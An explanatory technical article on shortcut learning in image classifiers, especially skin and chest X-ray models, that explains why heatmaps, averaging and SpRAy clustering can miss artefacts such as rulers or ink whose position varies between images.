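# Image shortcuts that change position, and how to detect them

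## What is a shortcut whose position varies?

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into categories, such as benign and malignant moles. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from thousands of labelled examples. Each label gives the correct category for an image but not the reason for it. If most training photographs of malignant moles happen to show a ruler, a network can score well by detecting rulers.

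*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), uses a stricter definition. It calls a correlation between the label and a feature irrelevant to the task spurious, and the correlation becomes a shortcut when a model bases its decisions on it. The same correlation in the data can therefore be a shortcut for one model but not for another.

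An artefact is a visible or measurable trace of how someone made or handled an image, such as a ruler, a text marker or a colour cast. It becomes a shortcut only if a model relies on it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of everyday photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a photographer's copyright tag. A classifier built on Fisher vectors, an older method, relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out markedly weakened its "horse" decision, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The output of a deep neural network fine-tuned on the same benchmark hardly changed when the tag was removed, so for that network the tag was an artefact but not a shortcut.

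Training rewards correct labels however the network arrives at them, so a network can learn to rely on the tag instead of the horse. According to the survey, this is more likely when the shortcut is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant features.

### Why a good test score proves little

Developers usually split their data at random into training and test sets, so both sets contain the same accidental correlations. Geirhos and colleagues show the consequence with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: judge the shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or use the location. All three give the same answers on a random test split, so developers can't tell from the test score which rule a network has learned. A simple three-layer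 network learned the location rule, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers placed the stars and moons elsewhere.

Tests on real data can miss a shortcut in the same way. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) examined skin images from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Coloured calibration patches appear in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. A random split carries this imbalance into the test set, so a model that detects only the patches can still classify nearly half of the benign test images correctly.

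Testing on images from other sources helps detect shortcuts, but it can miss those that are also present in the new images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the way several published COVID-19 detectors had been trained, with positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Some of the remaining performance may also have come from a shortcut, because patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images in both the training data and the X-rays from other hospitals, and a network could exploit that difference in either.

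### Fixed place, changing place, no place

Artefacts differ in where they lie in an image, which affects how they can be detected. The copyright tag on the horse pictures sits in the lower left corner. Many skin images have a dark border because the lens of the dermatoscope (the magnifier that doctors press against the skin) is round and the photograph is rectangular, as *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) explains. The border can be faint, strong or absent, but when present it runs around the edge. Lapuschkin and colleagues found another artefact in a fixed position, which the developers had introduced themselves. The developers' network accepts only square images, so they padded the rest, and the network learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the border.

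Skin images also contain many artefacts whose position varies. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) uses annotations for seven types: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches stuck to the skin. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) found dark borders in 9,187 of the 25,331 images in the ISIC 2019 collection, rulers in 3,445 and ink marks in 621. The ink can lie on bare skin, on hair or on the lesion itself. The coloured patches tend to lie near the edge of the picture, but their position along it varies. To imitate them, Nauta and colleagues drew ellipses near the borders and varied their location, size and shape at random. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, by Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), describes band-aids, probably the same objects, that occur mainly beside benign lesions.

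A rare artefact such as ink can still do harm. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a network on three sets of images of 130 lesions each. According to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019), the markings raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles, which led to more false alarms.

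In chest X-rays, the best-documented case is the drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Many X-rays in public collections were taken after treatment, so the tube tends to appear with the diagnosis. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite earlier work in which a network reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. (AUROC is the probability that the network scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing.) *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also reports worse performance on two large collections after excluding the images with drains. The size of the gap depends on the model. For classifiers built on MedCLIP, a network pre-trained on X-rays and medical text, Pedersen and colleagues measured a smaller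 gap, with 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. However, their drain labels were unreliable. Of five images they inspected, three were labelled "no drain" but had a small drain near an upper corner.

Text is the other frequent artefact in X-rays. Radiographers place a letter, often an "R", to mark the patient's right side. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a COVID-19 classifier that relied heavily on an "R" at the upper left. In other images from the same sample, the letter was missing, cropped away or in another font. DeGrave and colleagues' classifiers also depended on such markers, whose style differed between the sources of the positive and negative images. In *Localized Shortcut Removal*, Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) found text, markers and medical equipment in the corners of images from another COVID-19 collection.

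A diffuse shortcut has no position because it affects the whole image. Pahde and colleagues mention slight shifts of colour or brightness between scanners, and the tint that a laboratory's stain gives to tissue slides is similar. One device can leave both a diffuse trace and a localised one. In a Spanish X-ray collection that Pedersen and colleagues studied, the images from one manufacturer's machines have an "R" in the corner and may also carry a characteristic noise pattern. The researchers could not determine which of the two had affected their classifier.

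Whether an artefact's position is fixed or varying depends on the collection of images. *CAMEO* (2026) reports a ruler that recurs in the upper right corner of images in HAM10000, a skin image set, and blanks out that area. ISIC 2019 combines HAM10000 with other sets, so blanking out the same area might not cover every ruler in the combined collection.

Whether a shortcut's position varies also depends on what the position is measured against. The copyright tag stays in the same place in the frame, wherever the horse appears. A pacemaker stays in the same place in the body. Surgeons usually implant it below the collarbone, so it moves little between X-rays taken in a standard pose, and it appears lower in the picture if the patient does. Aligning the X-rays on the skeleton would roughly align the pacemakers too. No similar alignment would work for the ruler, because doctors lay it wherever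 there is room. Ink is an intermediate case, since doctors often draw it around the lesion but at whatever distance suits them.

### A changing place does not prevent learning

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, compared all three kinds by adding one of three artificial features to chest X-rays: faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a constant spot, or the same square in a random spot. In the training images, the feature was correlated with the pneumothorax label to a chosen degree; in the test images, it was equally common in both classes. They then took the share of diseased images that the network recognised when the feature agreed with the label, and subtracted the share it recognised when the feature contradicted the label. A difference of 0 means that the feature had no influence, and a difference of 1 means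 that the network found every case in the first group and none in the second.

| Agreement of feature and label in training | Noise | Square, constant place | Square, random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean training images) | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 75% | 0.445 | 0.387 | 0.201 |
| 85% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.423 |
| 95% | 0.939 | 0.912 | 0.791 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 |

When the square agreed perfectly with the label, the moving square dominated the network's decision almost as completely as the stationary one. When the agreement was weaker, it had roughly half the effect. Boland and colleagues found a similar but less pronounced pattern on skin images. At 75% agreement, the figure was 0.186 for the random square and 0.273 for the constant one, and at 100% there was no clear difference. Movement makes a network somewhat less likely to rely on a shortcut, but it can still rely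 on a real artefact such as the coloured patch, which never occurs with a malignant label.

### Channels and pooling

The reason lies in how convolutional networks, the most common type in these studies, process images. A convolutional layer has many small filters. It slides each filter over the whole image and computes how strongly the patch at each position matches, which gives a grid of numbers. The filter and its grid together form a channel, which detects one feature anywhere in the image. A layer with *m* channels on a grid of height *h* and width *w* produces *m* × *h* × *w* numbers. Channels in early layers respond to edges and corners. Channels in later layers combine these into larger patterns, and one of them may respond to evenly spaced tick marks.

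Many networks then apply spatial pooling, which replaces all the values of a channel with their maximum, mean or sum. If the tick-mark channel has the value 0.9 where the ruler lies and 0.1 everywhere else, its maximum is 0.9 whether the ruler is at the top or the bottom of the image. The final layer, which turns the pooled values into a category, receives the 0.9 without any coordinates, so one learned weight ("tick marks count towards malignant") applies wherever the ruler appears.

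Some convolutional networks can take location shortcuts. Müller and colleagues misled one with dots whose location gave away the class. Designs such as the widely used VGG16 end in fully connected layers, which can weight each position differently. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network could not, by design, take the location shortcut of the stars and moons, but this is too strong as a general rule.

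### What a heatmap is

To find out what a classifier relied on, researchers often compute a heatmap, or attribution map. It gives each pixel or region of one image a score, called its relevance, for its contribution to the model's output. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses a common colour scheme for tissue slides, in which red pixels support the category and blue pixels count against it.

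One way to calculate the scores is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced. LRP starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron *j* hands its relevance *R<sub>j</sub>* down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

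$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j*, in the simplest case the activation of *i* times the weight of the connection. The fractions for each *j* add up to 1, so the relevance in every layer, including the input pixels, sums to the output score.

Bach and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a network of seven neurons. Inputs 1, 2 and 3 feed neurons 4, 5 and 6, which feed output 7. In the invented numbers used here, the output is 10, and neurons 4, 5 and 6 contribute 5, 3 and 2, which are their relevances. Inputs 1 and 2 contributed to neuron 4 in the ratio 4 to 1, so they receive 4 and 1 from it. All three inputs contributed equally to neuron 5, so each receives 1. Inputs 2 and 3 contributed +3 and −1 to neuron 6, so they receive 3 and −1. The inputs' totals are 5, 5 and 0, which again sum to 10. Input 3 scores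 zero because the 1 it receives from neuron 5 cancels the −1 from neuron 6.

Conservation alone does not make a heatmap informative. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that preserves the total but gives every pixel the same sign, as if no part of an image ever counted against the decision. They therefore present LRP as a set of constraints that several formulas can satisfy, and the heatmaps differ somewhat depending on the formula.

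This calculation uses only a single image and the network's response to it, so if a ruler lies at the top left of one image and at the bottom right of the next, each heatmap can mark it where it lies. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that in the extreme case the explanation of one test image is enough to expose a classifier's reliance on the copyright tag. An analysis assumes a fixed position only if it combines the heatmaps of many images pixel by pixel, whether by averaging them or by clustering them, as spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) does. It then matches the pixel in row 40, column 60 of one map with the same pixel in the next, even if the two images show different things there. In Lapuschkin and colleagues' example of ship pictures, single heatmaps mark a wheelhouse, a sail or a bow, but their average marks the centre of the image. Achara, Manickam and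 colleagues (2026) write in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that pooling attribution evidence over a dataset presupposes that the shortcut contributes in a consistent place, and can hide shortcuts that vary by location.

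## Can a person find it by looking at heatmaps one at a time?

Since a heatmap can mark an artefact wherever it lies, the simplest way to search for a shortcut is to look through many heatmaps for marked features that should not matter. This worked in the COVID-19 audit by DeGrave and colleagues. They used expected gradients, a method that compares an X-ray with many reference X-rays and divides the difference in output among the pixels. In one negative image, the map marked the lungs but also the letter that shows the patient's side. In one positive image, the strongest relevance lay in the bottom corners, and in another the map marked only the diaphragm. The maps also marked arrows and other annotations found only in the source of the positive images.

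The researchers then tested whether the letters affected the network's prediction by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds as much in the positive image, and only four raised them as much in the negative one. The maps had also marked the shoulders in positive images, where the shoulders tend to sit at the upper edge. When the researchers moved the shoulders of a negative image up into the corners, the odds rose about 700-fold.

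The auditors had reason to suspect the letters because they knew that the positive and negative images came from different sources, and that an earlier pneumonia network had relied on text in X-rays. It also helped that the letters kept roughly the same place within each source, since they remain visible in the average of all its images. The audit therefore doesn't show that the same inspection would find a mark that can appear anywhere.

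Heatmaps are less conclusive without a follow-up experiment. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* used two kinds of heatmap on correctly recognised COVID-19 cases. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network, consistently marked the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. A finer map based on gradients (how much a small change in each pixel affects the output) also marked monitor wires, tubes and annotations. The researchers concluded only that the network was "possibly" relying on shortcuts.

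### When nobody has named the artefact

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied a harder case, in which an engineer receives a finished network without knowing what might be wrong with it. They used hand X-rays (estimating bone age), knee X-rays (grading arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single category: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They then compared networks that were shown to rely on the signal with normal networks that did not.

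Each of their three measures compares two heatmaps by structural similarity, a score for how alike two pictures look. They count scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

- The known-signal measure takes an image with the signal and compares the shortcut network's heatmap with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure takes an image without the signal and compares the shortcut network's heatmap with a normal network's. A high score is bad, because an engineer who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
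- The false-alarm measure takes an image with the signal and makes the same comparison between the two networks. A high score is bad here too, because the heatmap would incriminate a network that ignores the signal.

For the bone-age task, the scores were as follows. All four methods work with gradients.

| Heatmap method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
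|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The maps marked the tag when it was there, but they failed on the blur even though the researchers knew where to look. Judging by the false-alarm scores, the maps of normal networks looked moderately similar, so a highlighted tag may not mean that a network relies on it. Guided backpropagation had the best known-signal score for the tag and the worst scores on the other two measures, as expected, because its maps depend more on the image than on the network.

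Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that heatmaps give no warning when the signal is absent from the image. On their own scale, only the score for guided backpropagation clearly supports this. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39 for the tag, so the two networks' maps did differ. But maps from separately trained networks may differ anyway, and an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare its maps with.

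The user study is stronger evidence. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. The median ratings were:

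| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Heatmaps made people a little more doubtful about the shortcut network, but their median rating of 3 meant they were undecided. Warning them about possible signals did not lower the median further. Only participants who had been warned and also saw concept scores rejected the network. These scores measure how strongly a category depends on a feature that the user defines with example images, so someone must already suspect the tag to test for it.

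The paper also notes that a person inspecting heatmaps one at a time can find the signal only by picking an image that contains it and noticing that it dominates, or by picking an image without it and noticing that something is off. The map must also explain the category that the signal is tied to, because a map for "late puberty" may not reveal a tag that the network associates with "pre-puberty".

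Adebayo and colleagues describe pasting the tag onto the images but don't describe varying its position, so their study doesn't show how much worse people would do with a tag that moves. There is little reason to expect people to do better.

### Do the maps lack the information?

People may miss the shortcut because the heatmaps contain no trace of it, or because people overlook the trace. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued for the second explanation. They first criticised the earlier measures as hard to interpret. To test them, they invented one heatmap method that always exposes the shortcut and another that produces pure noise. The cause-for-concern measure gave the two methods nearly the same score, 0.991 and 0.996.

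Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a second classifier that predicts whether a heatmap came from a shortcut network. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind. The score is its accuracy on heatmaps from the remaining 60 networks, and guessing would give 0.5.

The images were simple computer-generated flat shapes (dSprites) and three-dimensional scenes (3dshapes). With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the classifier reached 0.72 to 0.83 on the flat shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on the scenes. On the scenes, it did almost as well with images that had no artefact and belonged to a category unconnected with the artefact. According to Cardozo and colleagues, a person sees no obvious sign of a shortcut in those maps.

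This shows that the heatmaps can contain the information, but it does not give an engineer a way to extract it. The second classifier was trained on 70 networks with exactly the shortcut it had to detect, and an engineer with one suspect network has no such collection. The artefacts also stayed in place: a square in the top left corner, a stripe nine pixels from the left edge, or noise over the whole image. The classifier may have learned to detect the square by checking one corner of the heatmap. It can't have relied on a fixed spot to detect the noise, but nobody has shown that it could detect a square that moves.

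*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) tested a wider range of methods on a realistic task, diagnosing an enlarged heart from chest X-rays. The researchers added one of three artefacts to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area that hides part of the picture. Five of the methods explain an already trained network. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM use gradients, Gifsplanation generates an altered X-ray, and LIME and SHAP use a simpler model to approximate the network's behaviour around one image. The sixth, Attri-Net, is itself a classifier that produces a map for each disease and bases its diagnosis on the maps alone.

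The researchers used only images whose diagnosis flipped when they added the artefact, to be sure the network relied on it. They then measured what share of the artefact's pixels were among the 10% with the highest relevance, and how much adding the artefact changed the heatmap. SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP was excellent at finding the tag but poor at finding the lines, probably because it scores whole patches of pixels, and one patch can cover a small tag but not a long thin line. Only Attri-Net marked the lines in a way a person could recognise. Guided backpropagation marked the artefacts about equally whether or not the network relied on them, which fits its poor false-alarm score in the earlier study.

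The tag always sat at the lower left, and the dark area always covered the lower part of the image. Sun and colleagues do not say whether the lines moved. Their scores compare each heatmap with the known outline of the artefact in the same image, so the test would work just as well with a moving tag. It is untested whether SHAP and Attri-Net would still do well, or whether a person would notice what they mark. The researchers list experiments with human viewers as future work.

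### A map in the right place does not clear the network

A person who checks heatmaps also draws the opposite conclusion, that the network must be sound if the relevance lies on the lungs. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) started from this belief but came to doubt it in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained networks with several techniques that discourage using anything outside a region marked as relevant. If heatmaps are a good guide, networks whose maps overlap more with that region should also do better on images in which the shortcut no longer works.

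In an artificial task, a network had to tell one cross from two, and the crosses could lie anywhere in the image. In training, a small box always appeared in the bottom left corner with one cross and in the bottom right corner with two. The test images swapped the corners, and an ordinary network got every answer wrong. Most techniques that moved the relevance away from the box also improved the answers. The exception was training on images with scrambled surroundings, so that the box never appeared in training. This improved the answers, but the heatmaps still marked the box in the test images.

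With real X-rays, better performance did not come with better-placed heatmaps. In one task, 90% of the pneumonia cases in training came from one X-ray view (from the front or from the back), and in the test images this was reversed. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.20, far worse than guessing, because the view now pointed to the wrong answer. One technique raised this to 0.68, but the overlap between heatmap and diseased area fell from 0.10 to 0.08 with one kind of heatmap and from 0.05 to 0.02 with another. The technique with the highest overlap, 0.17, produced a network that did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.49).

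The corner boxes appeared in two fixed places, and the shortcuts in the real X-rays were the hospital and the view, which change the whole picture. The study's warning therefore applies mainly to diffuse shortcuts. A ruler that changes position between images is localised, like the boxes, but Viviano and colleagues did not test a shortcut of this kind. They also note that their samples were small and that the training and test images differed greatly.

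A much larger test from November 2026 supports their doubts. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and examined 303,768 decisions by each, at that hospital and at others in California and Hanoi. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. For the convolutional network, the typical concentration was about the same for correct and false alarms. At the training hospital, concentration separated the two no better than chance (0.484, where 0.5 is guessing), while the network's confidence scored 0.646. Adding the heatmap score to the confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011.

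Chapagai and colleagues did not insert an artefact, so their study does not test the search for a particular shortcut. Their score does have an advantage for moving artefacts, because relevance on a marker outside the chest lowers the score wherever the marker is. The score would not detect reliance on a chest drain, which lies inside the chest. They also cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

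### What movement adds

None of these experiments moved a localised artefact at random and then asked people to find it. Boland and colleagues placed their square at random, but they did so to test a method of training networks to ignore it. Any account of how movement affects a human viewer therefore has to rely on reasoning and indirect evidence.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a test in which a small white marker sat in the top left corner of every training image of a car and none of the training images of cats. The network scored 98.0% on images with the marker and 63.0% on images without it. On marked images, the peak of the heatmap fell on the marker 96% of the time with a simple gradient map and 100% with Grad-CAM. On clean images, it still fell on the empty corner 56% and 92% of the time. A viewer who keeps seeing a blank corner highlighted therefore has a clue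 even without seeing a marked image. If the marker could lie anywhere, clean images would have no such corner, and this clue would probably disappear. The textbook adds that the maps can expose the shortcut "only if you know to check".

To find the artefact, a viewer needs images that contain it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to rely on an artificial patch and misclassified an image without it. Grad-CAM could not reveal the patch because it was not in the image.

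The number of heatmaps a person has to look at depends on how common the artefact is. If it occurs in a fraction $f$ of the images, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen images contains it is $1-(1-f)^n$. Rulers appear in 13.6% of the ISIC 2019 skin images, so 21 heatmaps give a 95% chance of including one. Ink appears in only 2.45%, so the same chance requires 121 heatmaps. Even then, the viewer has probably seen only a few heatmaps of images with ink, and can easily dismiss a single odd one.

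Viewers begin to suspect a shortcut when they see the same oddity in several heatmaps, which is harder to notice if the shortcut changes position. Three maps that all highlight the lower left corner stand out even if the viewer can't tell what is there. If the highlights are in three different places, the viewer has to recognise that the same thing lies under each of them. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) names both changing positions and rarity as reasons why traditional explanation methods miss shortcuts. Movement is less of a problem with conspicuous objects such as rulers, which people can recognise wherever they lie, although a pixel-by-pixel average cannot. It is more of a problem with faint or unfamiliar traces, such as the small drains missing from the labels for Pedersen and colleagues' X-rays.

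Finally, a viewer can't tell from a highlighted region which of its properties mattered. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, says that heatmaps rarely separate what caused a prediction from what merely accompanies it. A fixed position often makes a shortcut easier to recognise, since the corner of an X-ray contains no lung and anything highlighted there is suspect. But a moving artefact can end up on or beside the thing the network is supposed to judge. When doctors draw ink around a mole, a highlighted rim may mean that the network used the ink or the mole's irregular border, which is a real sign of melanoma. Similarly, a chest drain lies in the same part of the chest as the collapsed lung it treats. In such cases, even a viewer who looks at the right heatmap and notices the right spot can't tell from the map alone whether the network has taken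 a shortcut.

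## Why does a moving artefact disappear when heatmaps are averaged or clustered?

Inspecting thousands of heatmaps one by one is impractical, so researchers also combine them by computer. The simplest way is to average the maps of all images in a category. This worked for the horse photographs, whose maps Lapuschkin and colleagues scaled to the same shape and averaged. For the Fisher vector classifier, the average relevance was strongest along the bottom and in the lower left corner, where the copyright tag sits. For the neural network, which relied on the horses, the relevance lay around the centre.

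Averaging preserves only what appears at the same pixel in many heatmaps. Clustering looks more promising because it sorts the heatmaps into groups, so a rare artefact could form its own group. The best-known clustering method is SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper.

### How SpRAy works

An analyst usually runs SpRAy on one category at a time, since otherwise the clusters might simply correspond to the categories. It has six steps:

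1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the category, for example with LRP.
2. Shrink all the maps to one size. Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a grid of 20 by 20 cells over each map and added up the relevance in each cell.
3. Build a similarity graph, in which every map is a point and similar maps are linked.
4. Compute the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records the links, and its eigenvectors.
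5. Cluster the images by their values in the first few eigenvectors.
6. Look at the images and heatmaps in each cluster and decide whether what they share is a legitimate feature or a shortcut.

Step 3 needs a measure of similarity. In the 2019 version, two maps *i* and *j* have the similarity $w_{ij} = 1$ if either is among the *k* nearest neighbours of the other, and 0 if not. The number *k* is the logarithm of the number of images, or about 6 for 400 images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a graded alternative:

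$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of relevance values in map *i*, and $\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the two maps, cell by cell. The parameter σ sets how quickly the similarity falls as the maps grow more different. A third option is cosine similarity, which equals 1 if two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they have no marked cell in common:

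$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \frac{\sum_p h_{ip}\, h_{jp}}{\lVert h_i \rVert \, \lVert h_j \rVert}$$

Both formulas compare cell *p* of one map with cell *p* of the other, which is where the assumption of a fixed position enters.

The Laplacian is $L = D - W$, where *W* is the table of similarities and *D* is a diagonal matrix with the sum of each image's similarities. To see why its eigenvectors reveal groups, give each image *i* a number $v_i$. Then

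$$v^\top L v = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

This sum is small if linked images have nearly the same number. If the graph consists of two groups with no links between them, giving every image in one group the number 1 and every image in the other the number 0 makes the sum exactly zero. The Laplacian therefore has as many zero eigenvalues as there are unconnected groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so analysts look for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump, called the eigengap. The eigenvectors of these small eigenvalues give every image a few coordinates, which an ordinary clustering algorithm can use to separate the groups.

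### What SpRAy found

When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for the horse pictures, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth. They identified four strategies: recognising a horse with its rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide photographs. For the neural network's heatmaps, the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The same was true when they clustered the photographs themselves, so the tag stood out only in the heatmaps of the classifier that relied on it.

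The tag is a single shortcut, but it formed two clusters, probably because a square grid distorts upright and wide photographs differently, so the tag covers different cells in each. If so, even a small change in position was enough to split the group.

The researchers also used SpRAy to find the blue padding that the neural network relied on to recognise aeroplanes. They had missed it when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 categories by hand. To test the finding, they filled the padding in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, while uniform sky blue lowered it much less.

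In both discoveries, the artefact was always in the same place. The Fisher vector classifier was also especially likely to learn a shortcut with a fixed position. It computes its features separately for the whole image, for three strips and for four quarters, so it can weight the lower left quarter separately. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that this design encouraged it to rely on positions.

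Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended SpRAy to ImageNet in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, too many to study their eigenvalues by hand, so they ranked the categories by how clearly their clusters separate. In pixel space, they found a cluster of garbage trucks with the same watermark, and cartons with one watermark in the centre and another at the bottom right. "Laptop" scored highest because it contained many nearly identical pictures.

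They then checked by hand the 20 categories with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Within the top 20, a higher score was a good sign that a category contained a suspicious artefact. Among the others, the score barely predicted which categories had one, and some artefacts turned up even in the lowest 20. A low score therefore does not show that a category is free of artefacts. A low score is also expected when an artefact is present but its images never form a cluster.

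### A worked example

A small invented example shows why averaging or clustering heatmaps may not reveal a moving artefact. Each heatmap is an 8 by 8 grid whose relevance adds up to 1, and the lesion fills the four central cells. In a clean image, each of these cells has a relevance of 0.25. In an image with a ruler, the network relies mainly on the ruler, which occupies one of the 60 outer cells, chosen at random, and has a relevance of 0.6. The four central cells then have 0.1 each.

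In every ruler image, the ruler is six times as relevant as any cell of the lesion, so a person looking at the map would almost certainly notice it. But across many ruler images, each outer cell receives 0.6 only once in 60 images, so its average is 0.6/60 = 0.01. The central cells still average 0.10, so the average map highlights the lesion and the network appears sound.

The relevance in the 60 outer cells still adds up to 0.6, but it is spread so thinly that no single cell stands out. If the ruler were always in the same cell, that cell would average 0.6 and the other outer cells would average 0.

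An analyst usually averages the heatmaps of a whole category without knowing which images contain the artefact. Suppose a fifth of the images do, as with the copyright tag. A fixed ruler then has an average of 0.12 in its cell, which still stands out because the average is 0.22 in each central cell and 0 elsewhere. A moving ruler leaves only 0.002 in each outer cell. In general, the average is $f r / P$ for an artefact that appears in a fraction *f* of the images, receives relevance *r* and can lie in *P* places. A finer grid makes *P* larger and the average smaller.

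Clustering fails for a related reason. When two images have the ruler in different cells, their heatmaps overlap only on the lesion. The numerator of their cosine similarity is 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04. Each map has a squared length of 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40, so the similarity is 0.04/0.40 = 0.10. For a ruler image and a clean one, the numerator is 4 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.1 and the lengths are 0.632 and 0.5, so the similarity is 0.32, which is higher than between the two ruler images.

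| Pair of images | Ruler in different cells | Ruler always in the same cell |
|---|---|---|
| Two with a ruler | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| One with a ruler, one clean | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Two clean | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The images fall neatly into two groups when the ruler is fixed, but when it moves, every ruler image is more similar to the clean images than to other ruler images. The squared distance in the Gaussian formula gives the same order, at 0.72 between two ruler images and 0.45 between a ruler image and a clean one.

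In a collection of 40 ruler images and 160 clean ones, *k* is about 5. On average, a ruler image has its ruler in the same cell as fewer than one of the other 39. Most of its five nearest neighbours are therefore clean, so the links attach it to the clean group and the ruler images don't form a group of their own.

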